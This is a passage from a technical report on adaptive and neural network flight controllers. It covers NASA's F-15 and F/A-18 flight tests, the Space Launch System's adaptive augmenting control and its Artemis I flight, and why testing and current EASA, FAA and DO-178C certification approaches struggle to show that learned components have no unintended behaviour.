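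The locked tail also put unusual loads on the structure. With the left half 4 degrees from trim, the right half had to move another 3 degrees to balance the aircraft, and each aileron moved by more than 5.5 degrees to stop it rolling. The team kept to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit, but measured aileron loads occasionally reached 84%.

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft, then tracked an F-18 through the gun sight in a 3g turn. They rated their own aircraft's tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive about half a cycle late and reinforce the motion. On the rating scale, 1 means no tendency, 4 means an oscillation that does not grow, and 5 means one that does. The table gives the ratings for the locked tail with the network off and then on. Pilot B's ratings are for pitch.

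| Left tail locked at | Formation, pilot A | Formation, pilot B | Tracking, pilot A | Tracking, pilot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 3 → 4, later 3 | 4 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 5 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | – | 2 → 4 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 | – |

Bomben and colleagues conclude that the networks reduced the unwanted rolling somewhat but made the aircraft much more prone to pitch oscillation. The table supports this mainly for gun tracking, which demands tighter control. In formation, pilot B's pitch rating improved or stayed the same, but he reported sideways oscillations with the network on, which he rated 4 and 5 for the first two lock positions.

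The likely mechanism is that an abrupt stick movement briefly produces a large error, even on a healthy aircraft. The team found that such errors tended to drive the weights towards a high-gain controller, which could develop limit cycles. The adaptation did not harm handling when there was no failure, and it mostly helped with the canard failure. Pilot A's oscillation rating in formation improved from 4 to 1, although pilot B found the aircraft worse in roll during gun tracking.

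The pilots flew the small failures first and had learned to compensate by the time they reached the large ones, so their ratings partly reflect practice. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the large failures. The team also tuned the design extensively in simulation, and acknowledges that this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. An early version with very high gains had handled the simulated failures well while relying little on the network. Those gains left too little margin against structural vibration, so the engineers reduced them, and the design then relied much more on the network.

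### Better margins and weights that kept changing

The canard failure was milder in flight than in simulation, so NASA tried more negative multipliers. Bosworth measured the stability margins at each setting. Because the modified F-15 needed feedback to stay stable, its loop gain had a lower limit as well as an upper one. The table shows how far the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, in percentages converted from Bosworth's decibels.

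| Canard multiplier | Possible fall in gain, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

At −1.5, adaptation gave a barely stable aircraft reasonable margins. But the figures are for a frozen controller, because frequency analysis assumes constant gains. Bosworth therefore fixed the weights at their average values during the test manoeuvre, a sweep in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed.

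The weights changed in flight at nearly every manoeuvre, and with the larger failures some showed no clear sign of settling. The sweep caused an especially large change. When the pilot repeated it at −1.5 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely than before, but the loop gain had risen further and a resonance was starting to appear at about 2.4 cycles per second.

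Rohrs's sinusoidal command caused a similar problem. The aircraft cannot keep up with the fastest part of the sweep, and the learning rule raises the gain in response to the error. The higher gain also produced the better margins in the table, which mostly concern the danger of too little gain. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation reduces the margin at high frequency and could eventually excite the structure. He thinks a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect in normal service, where pilots do not fly frequency sweeps.

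Stability margin was not an input to the learning, so the design had only the limits on the weights to oppose the rise before the aircraft started to oscillate. Bosworth proposes feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation, or letting the reference model adapt too, so that the controller would not keep adapting toward a response the aircraft can no longer give.

### One adaptive gain for a rocket

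NASA's later experiments used simpler adaptation. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes three versions flown on an F/A-18 fighter with simulated failures. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. Adaptation is similarly limited on the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's Moon rocket. Its adaptive augmenting control multiplies a conventional controller's output by one varying gain per axis.

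A rocket's controller can interact dangerously with its structure even when the controller is not adaptive. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall et al., 2023) describes a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995 because its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending modes. The controller and the bending structure kept each other oscillating in a limit cycle until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. NASA wanted an adaptive component that could stop such an oscillation but would do almost nothing on a normal flight.

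Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, based their design on the X-15's MH-96. Instead of seeking the critical gain, the SLS controller returns to a gain of 1, which leaves the conventional controller unchanged. In the original version, the total gain is T = 0.5 + k, and k obeys

dk/dt = a·e²·(1 − k/1.5) − α·k·s − β·(T − 1)

The first term raises the gain when the rocket strays from its reference model. The error e combines the errors in angle and rotation rate. The bracket slows the rise as T approaches its upper limit of 2. The second term, which the designers call the spectral damper, lowers the gain when the controller's command contains unwanted oscillation. To measure this oscillation, the software passes the command through a filter that removes slow movements, squares the result and smooths it to give s. The last term, leakage, pulls T back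 to 1.

The balance between these terms determines the gain. In their simulations, Orr and VanZwieten used β = 0.05 per second, so with no error and no oscillation, T returns to 1 with a time constant of 20 seconds. If an oscillation makes α·s ten times as large as β, T settles at about 0.55. If there is no oscillation but a persistent error makes a·e² ten times as large as β, T settles at about 1.87. T always stays between 0.5 and 2, which matches the factor-of-two gain margin that rocket designers usually require in each direction.

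That range is also the main protection against the controller's errors. If the conventional loop is stable at half and at double its normal gain, no constant setting of T can destabilise the nominal rocket. But this argument does not cover a gain that keeps changing, and it assumes the rocket resembles its model.

### Making a fighter fly like a rocket

In late 2013, NASA tested the SLS software on an F/A-18. A dynamic inversion controller replaced the fighter's own pitch response with that of a simulated rocket, including the effects of its bending and sloshing fuel. In each run of about 70 seconds, the aircraft started with its nose 35 degrees up and pitched down at 0.75 degrees per second, close to the rocket's average rate before its boosters separate. NASA generally reports over 100 such runs, although the 2023 history by VanZwieten and colleagues also gives a figure of 95, which may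 exclude some of the special tests. The flights used only the pitch part of the SLS controller, so they could not reveal coupling between its three axes.

One set of tests used the fighter's real structure instead of a simulated one. The fuselage bends at about 9.5 cycles per second, and Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues set out to make that vibration unstable (*In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*). They first moved the tail with a programmed signal for a minute at a time and measured the response. A vibration at this frequency came back around the loop at about 1/28 of its size, far too weak to sustain itself, and with 33 degrees of lag.

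The engineers then added extra gain, a 0.025-second delay, and a filter that amplified the signal around 9.5 cycles per second. They predicted that the vibration would return at 1.46 times its size with about 193 degrees of lag, close enough to 180 for it to grow. They chose 1.46 so that the adaptive controller could still recover. Halving the gain would reduce it to 0.73, and the vibration would die away.

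With the adaptation off, the tail's oscillation grew quickly until the actuators reached their rate limit, then settled into a limit cycle that the pilot felt as vibration in the cockpit. With the adaptation on, the gain fell and the oscillation stayed much smaller. This was the first time an adaptive controller had suppressed such an interaction in flight on a crewed aircraft.

At the end of the next flight, the same settings produced a much weaker oscillation. The aircraft had about 3,000 pounds of fuel left, compared with 7,200 the first time, and Wall's team thinks the change in mass altered how the fuselage bent. In tests with a second motion sensor, farther forward, four runs at or near the predicted settings produced almost no oscillation. The limit cycle appeared only on the fifth run, with more gain and less delay than predicted.

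These engineers were looking for the oscillation, had measured the vibration in flight and could adjust the gain and delay between runs, yet they missed it four times. Flights without oscillation at one fuel load are therefore weak evidence that it won't occur at another. The evidence that the controller suppresses vibration is stronger, because the controller reduced it even when the instability differed from the prediction.

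### The pilot and the spectral damper

The team also used these flights to test what would happen if astronauts steered the rocket by hand. NASA had no official design for manual steering, so the team built a prototype in which the stick commanded a pitch rate. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues report 25 trajectories by two pilots, covering normal flight and five kinds of failure.

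The pilots' stick movements were fast enough for the spectral damper to detect them as unwanted oscillation. The controller lowered the gain and the simulated rocket responded less, so the pilot moved the stick harder, which lowered the gain again. A sharp stick movement could lower the MH-96's gain in the same way. In three of the four comparisons with no failure, adaptation left oscillation ratings the same or worse and increased workload and tracking errors.

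Pilot technique strongly affected how the adaptive gain behaved. In one case, the simulated rocket met a strong change in wind and two of its steering actuators failed. Ideally, the gain would have stayed near 1 until the failure and then risen towards 2. On pilot A's first attempt, the gain swung between its lowest and highest values, which made the response unpredictable, and he rated the growing oscillation "a good, solid five". On his second attempt, he stopped trying for tight control, and the gain behaved much as it did under the autopilot. He rated that attempt 4.

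Adaptation also helped in some of the failures. Pilot B completed the trajectory with it, but without it his commands made the sloshing fuel unstable, and the simulated rocket exceeded its load limit after about 48 seconds. The loop gain really was too high in that case, so lowering it was the right response whatever caused the oscillation.

Hanson and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that oscillation in the damper's frequency band means the gain is too high. A pilot's commands can make this assumption false even when every component works correctly. The researchers recommend against combining this controller with manual steering unless NASA changes the design. They suggest making the damper less sensitive to pilot commands, filtering fast movements out of those commands, or using a stick that becomes stiffer when the pilot moves it quickly. Changing the prototype steering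 mode looked easier than changing the adaptive controller, which was far along in development and might behave differently under the autopilot if changed.

Training pilots to fly gently would be a less dependable remedy, because astronauts would probably take over only after something had failed, when people tend to make larger and quicker corrections.

### What each analysis could detect

From 2014 to 2016, NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme examined the controller with several methods. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain why the standard analyses were not enough. Linear analysis cannot represent the adaptation properly because, for example, the term that raises the gain depends on e², which vanishes when linearising around zero error. Ordinary simulations included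 the adaptive controller but rarely caused it to adapt.

The team used Lyapunov analysis to look for a proof that the tracking error would shrink. They found one that covered only the error term and the leakage, and they had to change the design to get it. The original design used one error signal to drive the adaptation and multiplied a different one by the gain, but the proof requires the same signal in both places. NASA adopted the recommended changes. The proof still omits the spectral damper and the limits on the actuators and the adaptive gain.

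**Fixed-gain analysis** held the adaptive gain at values from 0.5 to 2 and recalculated how the rocket would respond. This can reveal a setting that would leave too little margin. It cannot detect an instability that comes from the gain's movement. To see how that could happen, let x be the nose's angle from its target in a loop with no damping:

d²x/dt² = −k·x

With any fixed positive gain k, the nose swings back and forth at a constant size. Suppose instead that k is 0.5 whenever the nose moves away from the target and 2 whenever it moves back. If the nose leaves the target at speed v, it travels out to v/√0.5 and returns at speed √2 · v/√0.5, or 2v. The speed doubles on every half-swing. A little damping would make the motion stable at every fixed gain but would not stop this growth.

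**The circle criterion** covers this kind of danger. It gives a condition under which a linear loop stays stable however its gain varies within a chosen range, and NASA used it to check whether 0.5 to 2 was a reasonable range for the SLS. VanZwieten and colleagues note a limitation: the theorem assumes a gain without memory, but the adaptive gain depends on what has happened before. This seems less serious than it sounds, because a guarantee for every variation within the range includes those the adaptation produces. A larger weakness is that the analysis used the nominal rocket and did not account for modelling errors. The criterion is also conservative, so a loop can fail it and still be stable.

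**Time-domain margins** came from the detailed simulation of the rocket, in which engineers raised or lowered the conventional controller's gain, or added delay, until the rocket became unstable. With the adaptation off, the gain margins agreed with the usual frequency calculations to within 0.2 decibels. Turning the adaptation on increased the gain margins by an average of 5 decibels, so the gain error could be about 1.8 times as large. It also reduced the phase margin by about 5 degrees, where the guideline is a margin of 30 degrees. This method included the whole adaptive law, but the result depends partly on when the test begins, because a rocket can fly through a brief period of instability without diverging.

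Monte Carlo simulations of the rocket's flight randomly varied about 450 quantities, such as winds, thrust and fuel slosh. The adaptive part had little effect because the conventional controller could already handle these variations. This is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal flight, but little evidence of how it behaves when it is needed. Doubling most of the variations made only a modest difference, but those runs did not enlarge the variations in structural bending.

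**Stress cases** therefore forced the controller to adapt. The team simulated 48 flights with faults such as extreme aerodynamic forces or a badly wrong model of the structure. In one flight without adaptation, the controller and the bending structure sustained an oscillation that would have worn out the steering actuators. Adaptation lowered the gain and the actuators survived, although they exceeded their specified workload near the end. Such cases test the complete loop under severe conditions, but they cover only the faults that someone thought to include.

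The spectral damper still lacked a stability analysis, so engineers turned to describing functions, the method Orr's group used on the X-15. According to the 2023 paper by VanZwieten and colleagues, this analysis helped the team deal with rare unintended behaviours that had appeared in simulation. One hazard was that the adaptive gain could start cycling when the law drove it to its upper or lower limit. The version that flew smooths the gain with a second-order filter, partly to prevent this cycling.

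Together, these methods cover much more than any one of them alone, but neither the proof nor the circle criterion covers a badly mismodelled rocket whose actuators are at their limits. NASA relied on simulations of particular cases for that combination. None of the methods included a pilot, so the assessment did not resolve the problem found on the F/A-18.

### Artemis I

The adaptive controller flew on the first SLS launch, the uncrewed Artemis I mission of 16 November 2022, and stayed active until the main engines shut down. Its gain generally remained within 10% of 1, except in yaw from about 110 to 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust did not match exactly. NASA had expected adaptation at this point, and the gain stayed within the range predicted by the Monte Carlo simulations.

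The designers wanted this from a normal flight, but it also means that the flight barely tested the controller's ability to rescue a failing rocket. The evidence for that ability still comes from the F/A-18 flights and the simulations.

The one difference from the pre-flight simulations was that the roll gain moved more after the boosters separated. Engineers attributed this to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. When they added the friction to their models, the simulated rocket also showed more roll activity.

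## Why tests alone cannot show absence, and what certification rules ask for

Arguably, no number of tests could show that an adaptive or learned component is free of unintended functionality, although engineers would learn more about the adaptive controller from more flights than they did from Artemis I. Most of the argument appears in the FAA study by Wilkinson and colleagues. The component's parameters can take infinitely many values, and those values depend on the flight so far, so testers may not know what result to expect. Coverage tools record which code the tests have run, but the behaviour depends on the parameter values. Tests compare behaviour with requirements, and nobody can list the behaviours that no requirement covers.

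Each premise is at least partly true, but some apply equally to conventional software, and analysis can address some much better than others.

### Infinitely many parameter values

Wilkinson and colleagues write that an adaptive system has infinitely many possible parameter values, even if its designers restrict the range. Nobody can therefore check every requirement at every value by review, test or conventional analysis.

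The set is technically finite, because a flight computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit parameter has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a simulator that ran 1,000 cases a second could test them all in 50 days. Testing every combination of two such parameters would take about 580 million years, so in practice the set can be treated as infinite.

Engineers certify conventional controllers without testing them at every airspeed, even though airspeed varies continuously. They rely on equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program should treat the same way, so one test can stand for the whole group. If a requirement limits the elevator command to 20 degrees, commands of 25 and 40 degrees belong to the same class, since both should produce 20. A programmer can see the boundary of that class in the code.

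Learned gains also have equivalence classes, such as the gains on either side of the stability limit of 17.03 in Rohrs's counterexample. But that limit isn't in the controller's code, because it depends on a lag in the plant that the designer did not know about.

Engineers usually respond by keeping each parameter within bounds and analysing the whole range. For the delayed heading loop described earlier, a few lines of algebra cover every constant gain between 0 and 1. Where the algebra is too hard, a weaker analysis can still make a small number of tests sufficient. Suppose engineers need a phase margin of at least 30 degrees for gains from 0 to 10, and can prove that the margin never changes by more than 3 degrees per unit of gain. They measure the margin at gains of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and find at least 33 degrees each time. Every gain in the range is within one unit of a test, so the margin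 is at least 30 degrees throughout. The limit of 3 degrees per unit has to come from a model of the plant, because the tests cannot supply it. Wilkinson and colleagues list this kind of partitioning by continuity as a possible technique but do not develop it.

The analysis also has to cover changes in the parameters because, as an earlier example showed, a gain that switches between two safe values can still make a loop unstable.

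The Honeywell engineers who carried out the second phase of the FAA study recommend confining each learned parameter to a known and verifiable range, with a fallback if it leaves that range. The NASA researchers who carried out the first phase warn that this may be infeasible for a controller that adapts its gains directly, and that there may be no baseline to fall back on. Both could be right, depending on the aircraft. Limits of 0.5 and 2 suited the Space Launch System because designers already expected its conventional controller to tolerate that range, but an aircraft that has lost part of its tail may need gains that nobody has analysed.

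### Results that depend on history

Testers may not know the correct output of an adaptive system because its state, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it, "has evolved through learning, is unobservable, and, therefore, unknown". "Unobservable" is too strong for a test aircraft, since NASA recorded the weights of the F-15's neural network in flight. According to the appendix to Wilkinson's study, the example controller is deterministic once the starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. A tester can therefore load a chosen set of values, repeat a manoeuvre and get the same result.

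The number of possible histories is a more serious obstacle. If a flight consists of ten manoeuvres and each can be one of five kinds, there are nearly 10 million possible sequences. The order and number of manoeuvres can matter, as they did on the F-15, where repeating a stick sweep without resetting the network drove one weight to its limit.

Designers can shorten the history by resetting the controller before each flight. In Rohrs's example, a constant disturbance of 0.3 takes about 22 hours to destabilise the loop, which is longer than any scheduled airline flight. But a disturbance of 1.0 takes about two hours. Resetting also discards whatever the controller has learned correctly.

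Even with a known starting state, testers have to decide what the right response is. They can simulate the same algorithm and compare the outputs. This checks that the flight computer runs the algorithm correctly, but a mistake in the algorithm would appear in both outputs. Testers can instead check a property that every acceptable response should have, for example that the pitch-rate error falls below half a degree per second within five seconds. They can do that without knowing the learned state. But they must choose the right property, and a small structural vibration could pass this test while wearing out the actuators.

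### Coverage of code and coverage of numbers

Suppose a program multiplies the tracking error by the measured pitch rate, adds the result to the gain, and sets the gain to 10 if it exceeds 10. Two tests, one where the gain exceeds 10 and one where it doesn't, run every line and produce both outcomes of the only decision. Structural coverage is complete, even though the tests may have included only a few of the gains between 0 and 10.

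Neural networks are an extreme case. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

This premise is true, but structural coverage could not reveal instability in conventional controllers either. It can still expose stray code in the ordinary software around a network. Developers do lose a useful sign that they have not tested enough. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a measure of how completely tests had covered the learned states, but wrote in 2016 that none was known. The next section examines coverage measures that researchers have since proposed for trained networks.

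### No list to test against

DO-178C calls for robustness tests, which check that the software can handle abnormal inputs. But a person still has to choose those inputs and recognise a bad result, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that developers could assemble an adequate set of inputs for exposing unintended functionality in an adaptive controller.

Developers don't need to list bad behaviours if they can describe the acceptable ones. A requirement to keep the pitch rate, angle of attack and structural loads within stated limits rules out any behaviour that would exceed them, even behaviour nobody had imagined. Tests can only sample the cases such a requirement covers, whereas a proof can cover them all, as long as the aircraft behaves like the model used in the proof.

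The analysis still depends on the list of limits being complete. A team that had set limits on rotation and loads but none on actuator wear might have accepted the oscillation that threatened the steering actuators in one Space Launch System simulation. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that there are "no known stopping criteria" for deciding that a set of requirements is complete. Analysis offers no good way to settle this, and the problem applies to any complex aircraft system, adaptive or not.

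### How many failure-free hours?

Testing might at least show that dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a failure-free test still leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

The usual target for catastrophic failures is no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Supporting that figure by testing takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

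Flight-test programmes are tiny by comparison. The X-15's adaptive controller flew 64 times without the loss of the aircraft. The same calculation, done per flight, shows that the chance of loss on each flight could still have been as high as 4.6%. On the 65th flight, the aircraft was lost and the pilot died. Counting losses also leaves out other evidence. Earlier flights had shown oscillations and badly set gains, which were better evidence of the danger than the number of safe landings.

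The formula also relies on assumptions that adaptive systems can easily violate. The test flights must contain the same mix of conditions as service, and observers must notice every failure. The system must stay the same from one flight to the next, but it changes if learning carries over. The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. The drift in Rohrs's example is harmless for 22 hours and then destabilises the loop, so a million two-hour tests, each starting from a reset controller, would never reach the instability.

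Engineers can reduce the number of test hours. Suppose an adaptive controller matters only after damage that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. It can then fail in one damage event out of 10,000 and still meet the 10⁻⁹ target, and 30,000 successful trials would support that figure. A simulator could run them in a reasonable time. But engineers must know how often the damage occurs, trust the simulator to represent a damaged aircraft, and show separately that the controller does no harm during the other 99,999 hours.

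Proofs can also reduce the testing. Suppose engineers are 99% confident, from a proof and from measurements of its assumptions, that a certain fault is absent. If it is present, its failure rate λ is unknown. After n failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is at most about

(0.01/0.99) · λ · e^(−λn)

A high rate would probably have shown up in the tests and a low one does little harm, so the worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/n, where the expected rate is 0.0037/n. Bringing this down to 10⁻⁹ takes about 3.7 million hours of testing, roughly 800 times fewer than before. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure was an upper bound at 95% confidence, not an expected rate. The result also depends entirely on the 99%, which does not come from the tests.

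Developers of conventional software do not demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing either. DO-178C assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect, and calls for more rigorous development and checking at the higher levels. Engineers also rely on reviews and on tracing code to requirements. Learned components create a special problem because they weaken that other evidence, so assurance depends more on testing.

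### Where DO-178C breaks down

Wilkinson and colleagues went through the standard's objectives for one flight controller, which learns by comparing the aircraft's response with an expected one. The learned values take effect only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. The team chose this design partly because engineers could model it accurately, and left out programs that rewrite themselves or evolve by random mutation. The table lists the main difficulties they found.

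| Objective | Difficulty with the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Divide system requirements into software requirements | Stability belongs to the whole loop, and developers may lose it when they divide the requirements |
| Trace requirements to code and back | The trace may not show the complete behaviour or the absence of unintended functionality |
| Test normal and abnormal inputs | Testers cannot cover every combination of input and learned state |
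| Write correct test procedures | Testers may be unable to predict the right result, especially while the controller is still learning |
| Measure structural coverage | Complete coverage of the code says little about coverage of the learned states |
| Check the use of time and memory | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned |

Other objectives, including following coding standards and keeping software components from interfering with one another, seemed no harder to meet than usual. The team ran out of resources before settling every case.

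Its main proposal is to do more of the work before software development begins, by setting five safety objectives for the system:

- Developers must show that the adaptation is stable and converges.
- Monitors must check during flight that this remains true.
- The adaptive algorithm must take control only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off must not cause a dangerous jolt.
- It must not learn from noise, or drift away from good values when the flight supplies little useful information.

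These five address several of the problems in this report. Under the first, developers would write down the assumptions behind a stability proof and build monitors that detect when the aircraft violates them. On the X-15, such a monitor could have checked whether the tail was moving at its maximum speed. The last would rule out the drift in Rohrs's counterexample, and the study suggests using a dead zone to do this. But none of the five mentions the pilot, whose stick movements upset the adaptive gain in NASA's F/A-18 tests in late 2013.

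Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of testing was "insuperable unless guided by analysis". They recommended mathematical models and formal methods, which use software to prove properties of a design. Even these would not satisfy the strictest coverage objective, which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. They still thought the existing regulations needed no major change. That judgement about the rules is plausible, but developers could not follow the proposed route because the equivalence classes and coverage measures it needed for learned states did not exist.

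Jacklin had identified similar gaps for NASA in 2008, including the lack of an agreed certification plan, of tools for analysing whether learning converges, and of measures for judging an adaptive controller in abnormal flight. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), the Rockwell Collins and SIFT study mentioned at the start of this report, describes "serious barriers" to deploying adaptive and AI algorithms in aircraft.

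The FAA study sounds more optimistic, probably because the Honeywell team analysed a single design, chosen for being easy to model, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues surveyed a wide range of adaptive and AI algorithms and the gaps for each. The FAA study's conclusion that the current rules would suffice is best read as applying to controllers that are similarly easy to model.

### Learning assurance in Europe

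Regulators have since concentrated on networks that finish learning before flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) describes how EASA is working with other organisations to develop a guidance framework for AI-based systems. A central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

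Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists "Ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the main challenges its guidelines address. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that one objective is to establish quantifiable limits on how badly a network might perform on inputs it was not trained on.

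Such a limit is useful but falls well short of showing absence. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on a million test images drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service. By the same calculation as for flight hours, its true error rate could still be 3 in a million, or about one mistake every nine hours at ten images a second. A single mistake may do no harm if the controller averages several images, but consecutive images look much alike, so mistakes are likely to come in runs. The network's steering also affects which images it receives next, so test images from well-flown approaches may not represent those that follow a steering error.

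EASA also limits where developers may use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none that contain items at level A or B. This excludes any network whose failure could be catastrophic, such as one in a primary flight controller. If engineers cannot fully explain how a network works, the agency expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

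Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. These categories do not settle whether a system may learn in flight, because supervised learning can continue during flight, as it did in the Honeywell team's example controller.

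The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, covers reinforcement learning. But this kind of training can also finish before take-off, so covering it does not by itself allow controllers that keep adapting in flight.

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage "unexpected behaviour" after deployment. This sensible precaution implies that pre-flight assurance may not catch everything.

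### The delayed industry standard

ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is the standard most likely to give European and American developers a common process. It is still a draft, six months behind its June 2026 target, and EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and examples of its use in mid-2027. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, which may explain some of the delay.

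SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the scope of the standard's first issue as "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", up to level C. Developers must still assess what could happen if the function fails, and may not use the standard if that assessment calls for level A or B. According to the presentation, learning must take place offline, so the standard excludes controllers that learn in flight. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

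SAE International and EUROCAE describe a systematic approach to "limit development errors and unintended behaviors at the system level". Limiting unintended behaviour is a weaker aim than the confidence in its absence that DO-178C requires, but it may more honestly reflect what developers can show from data.

A more doubtful statement in the same presentation is that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Smith and colleagues' lane-keeping network is a counterexample, because it would score very well against its reference data while the car followed outdated markings into the next lane. A developer could catch this by checking the requirements at system level, a step the draft also calls for.

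### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual projects. It has approved a way for Collins Aerospace to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company chose this function for a trial because the pilot remains in control and the software is only level D. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The older algorithm should make testing easier because it can supply an expected answer for inputs that were not in the training data, but a network trained to land a damaged aircraft would have no such reference.

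In meetings with industry, the FAA has set out characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence from the finished system. They include the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The agency worries that ED-324 pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the deployed model. This concern is reasonable for flight control because a careful process can still produce a component that interacts badly with a particular aircraft.

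However, the FAA's definition of unintended behaviour leaves a gap. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency uses the term for a model's output when the input lies outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work. Output from inputs inside the domain counts as intended. Reinforcement learning tuned the heading controller in a simulator without sensor delay, and on the real aircraft the controller swings the heading back and forth by a degree. Every heading it receives is ordinary, so under this definition each output would be intended, even though nobody wanted the oscillation. Developers could close the gap by including sensor delay in the domain, but only if they had already recognised that it mattered.

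*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report for the FAA, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This goes further than the FAA's 2024 roadmap, in which the agency preferred existing methods unless they were clearly inadequate. The project assessed verification methods and monitors that act during flight, and the report calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report is less current than its June 2026 publication date suggests. Its abstract specifies no test for unintended behaviour and does not discuss learning in flight.

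The first issue of ED-324 will therefore offer no route to approval for controllers that adapt in flight, and the FAA plans to begin with models that no longer change. An applicant would have to negotiate special terms with the regulator. The five objectives in the 2016 study would be a reasonable starting point, but the applicant would need to add requirements for the pilot and for the actuators' limits.

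## Analysing neural network controllers that no longer learn

If a fixed neural network has only a few inputs, such as speeds, distances and angles, software can sometimes prove that a statement holds for every combination of input values in a region, instead of testing only a sample. Networks that read camera images have thousands of inputs and are much harder to analyse this way.

### From test points to the gaps between them

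The fuel gauge described at the start of this report is a simple case. The lookup table it replaced needed one dimension per sensor, so a table for six sensors with 20 entries each would have 64 million cells. Readings from sensors in the same tank are related, and a network can use this. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the developers' analysis guaranteed acceptable bounds on the network's nonlinearities.

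One way to get such a guarantee is to limit the network's slope. Suppose the network has one sensor reading x as its input and computes

y = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + …

The slope of tanh, an S-shaped function, never exceeds 1, so the slope of y never exceeds |v₁w₁| + |v₂w₂| + … Say this sum is 40 litres per centimetre, and the shape of the tank limits the true slope to 30. The engineers test the gauge every half centimetre and find errors of at most 5 litres. Every reading is within a quarter of a centimetre of a test, so the error cannot exceed 5 + 0.25 × (40 + 30), or 22.5 litres. With a test every millimetre, the limit falls to 8.5 litres.

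The reference figure of 30 comes from the tank rather than the network. A flight controller often has no such reference, because nobody knows the single correct elevator command for every combination of speed and angle. Wilkinson and colleagues add that engineers often cannot trace a network to its requirements by inspecting it, so they have to show that its behaviour meets the requirements.

### Counting active units

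Most of the networks below are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated. A unit counts as active when its input is positive, or sometimes only when it exceeds a higher threshold. The measure is meant to be the equivalent, for networks, of structural coverage for code.

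A small example shows how little it can guarantee. This network is supposed to return its input unchanged:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.52)

Two tests, at x = 1 and x = −1, give the right answers and switch every unit both on and off, so coverage is complete. But at x = 0.51 the output is 1.51, because the last three units form a narrow spike.

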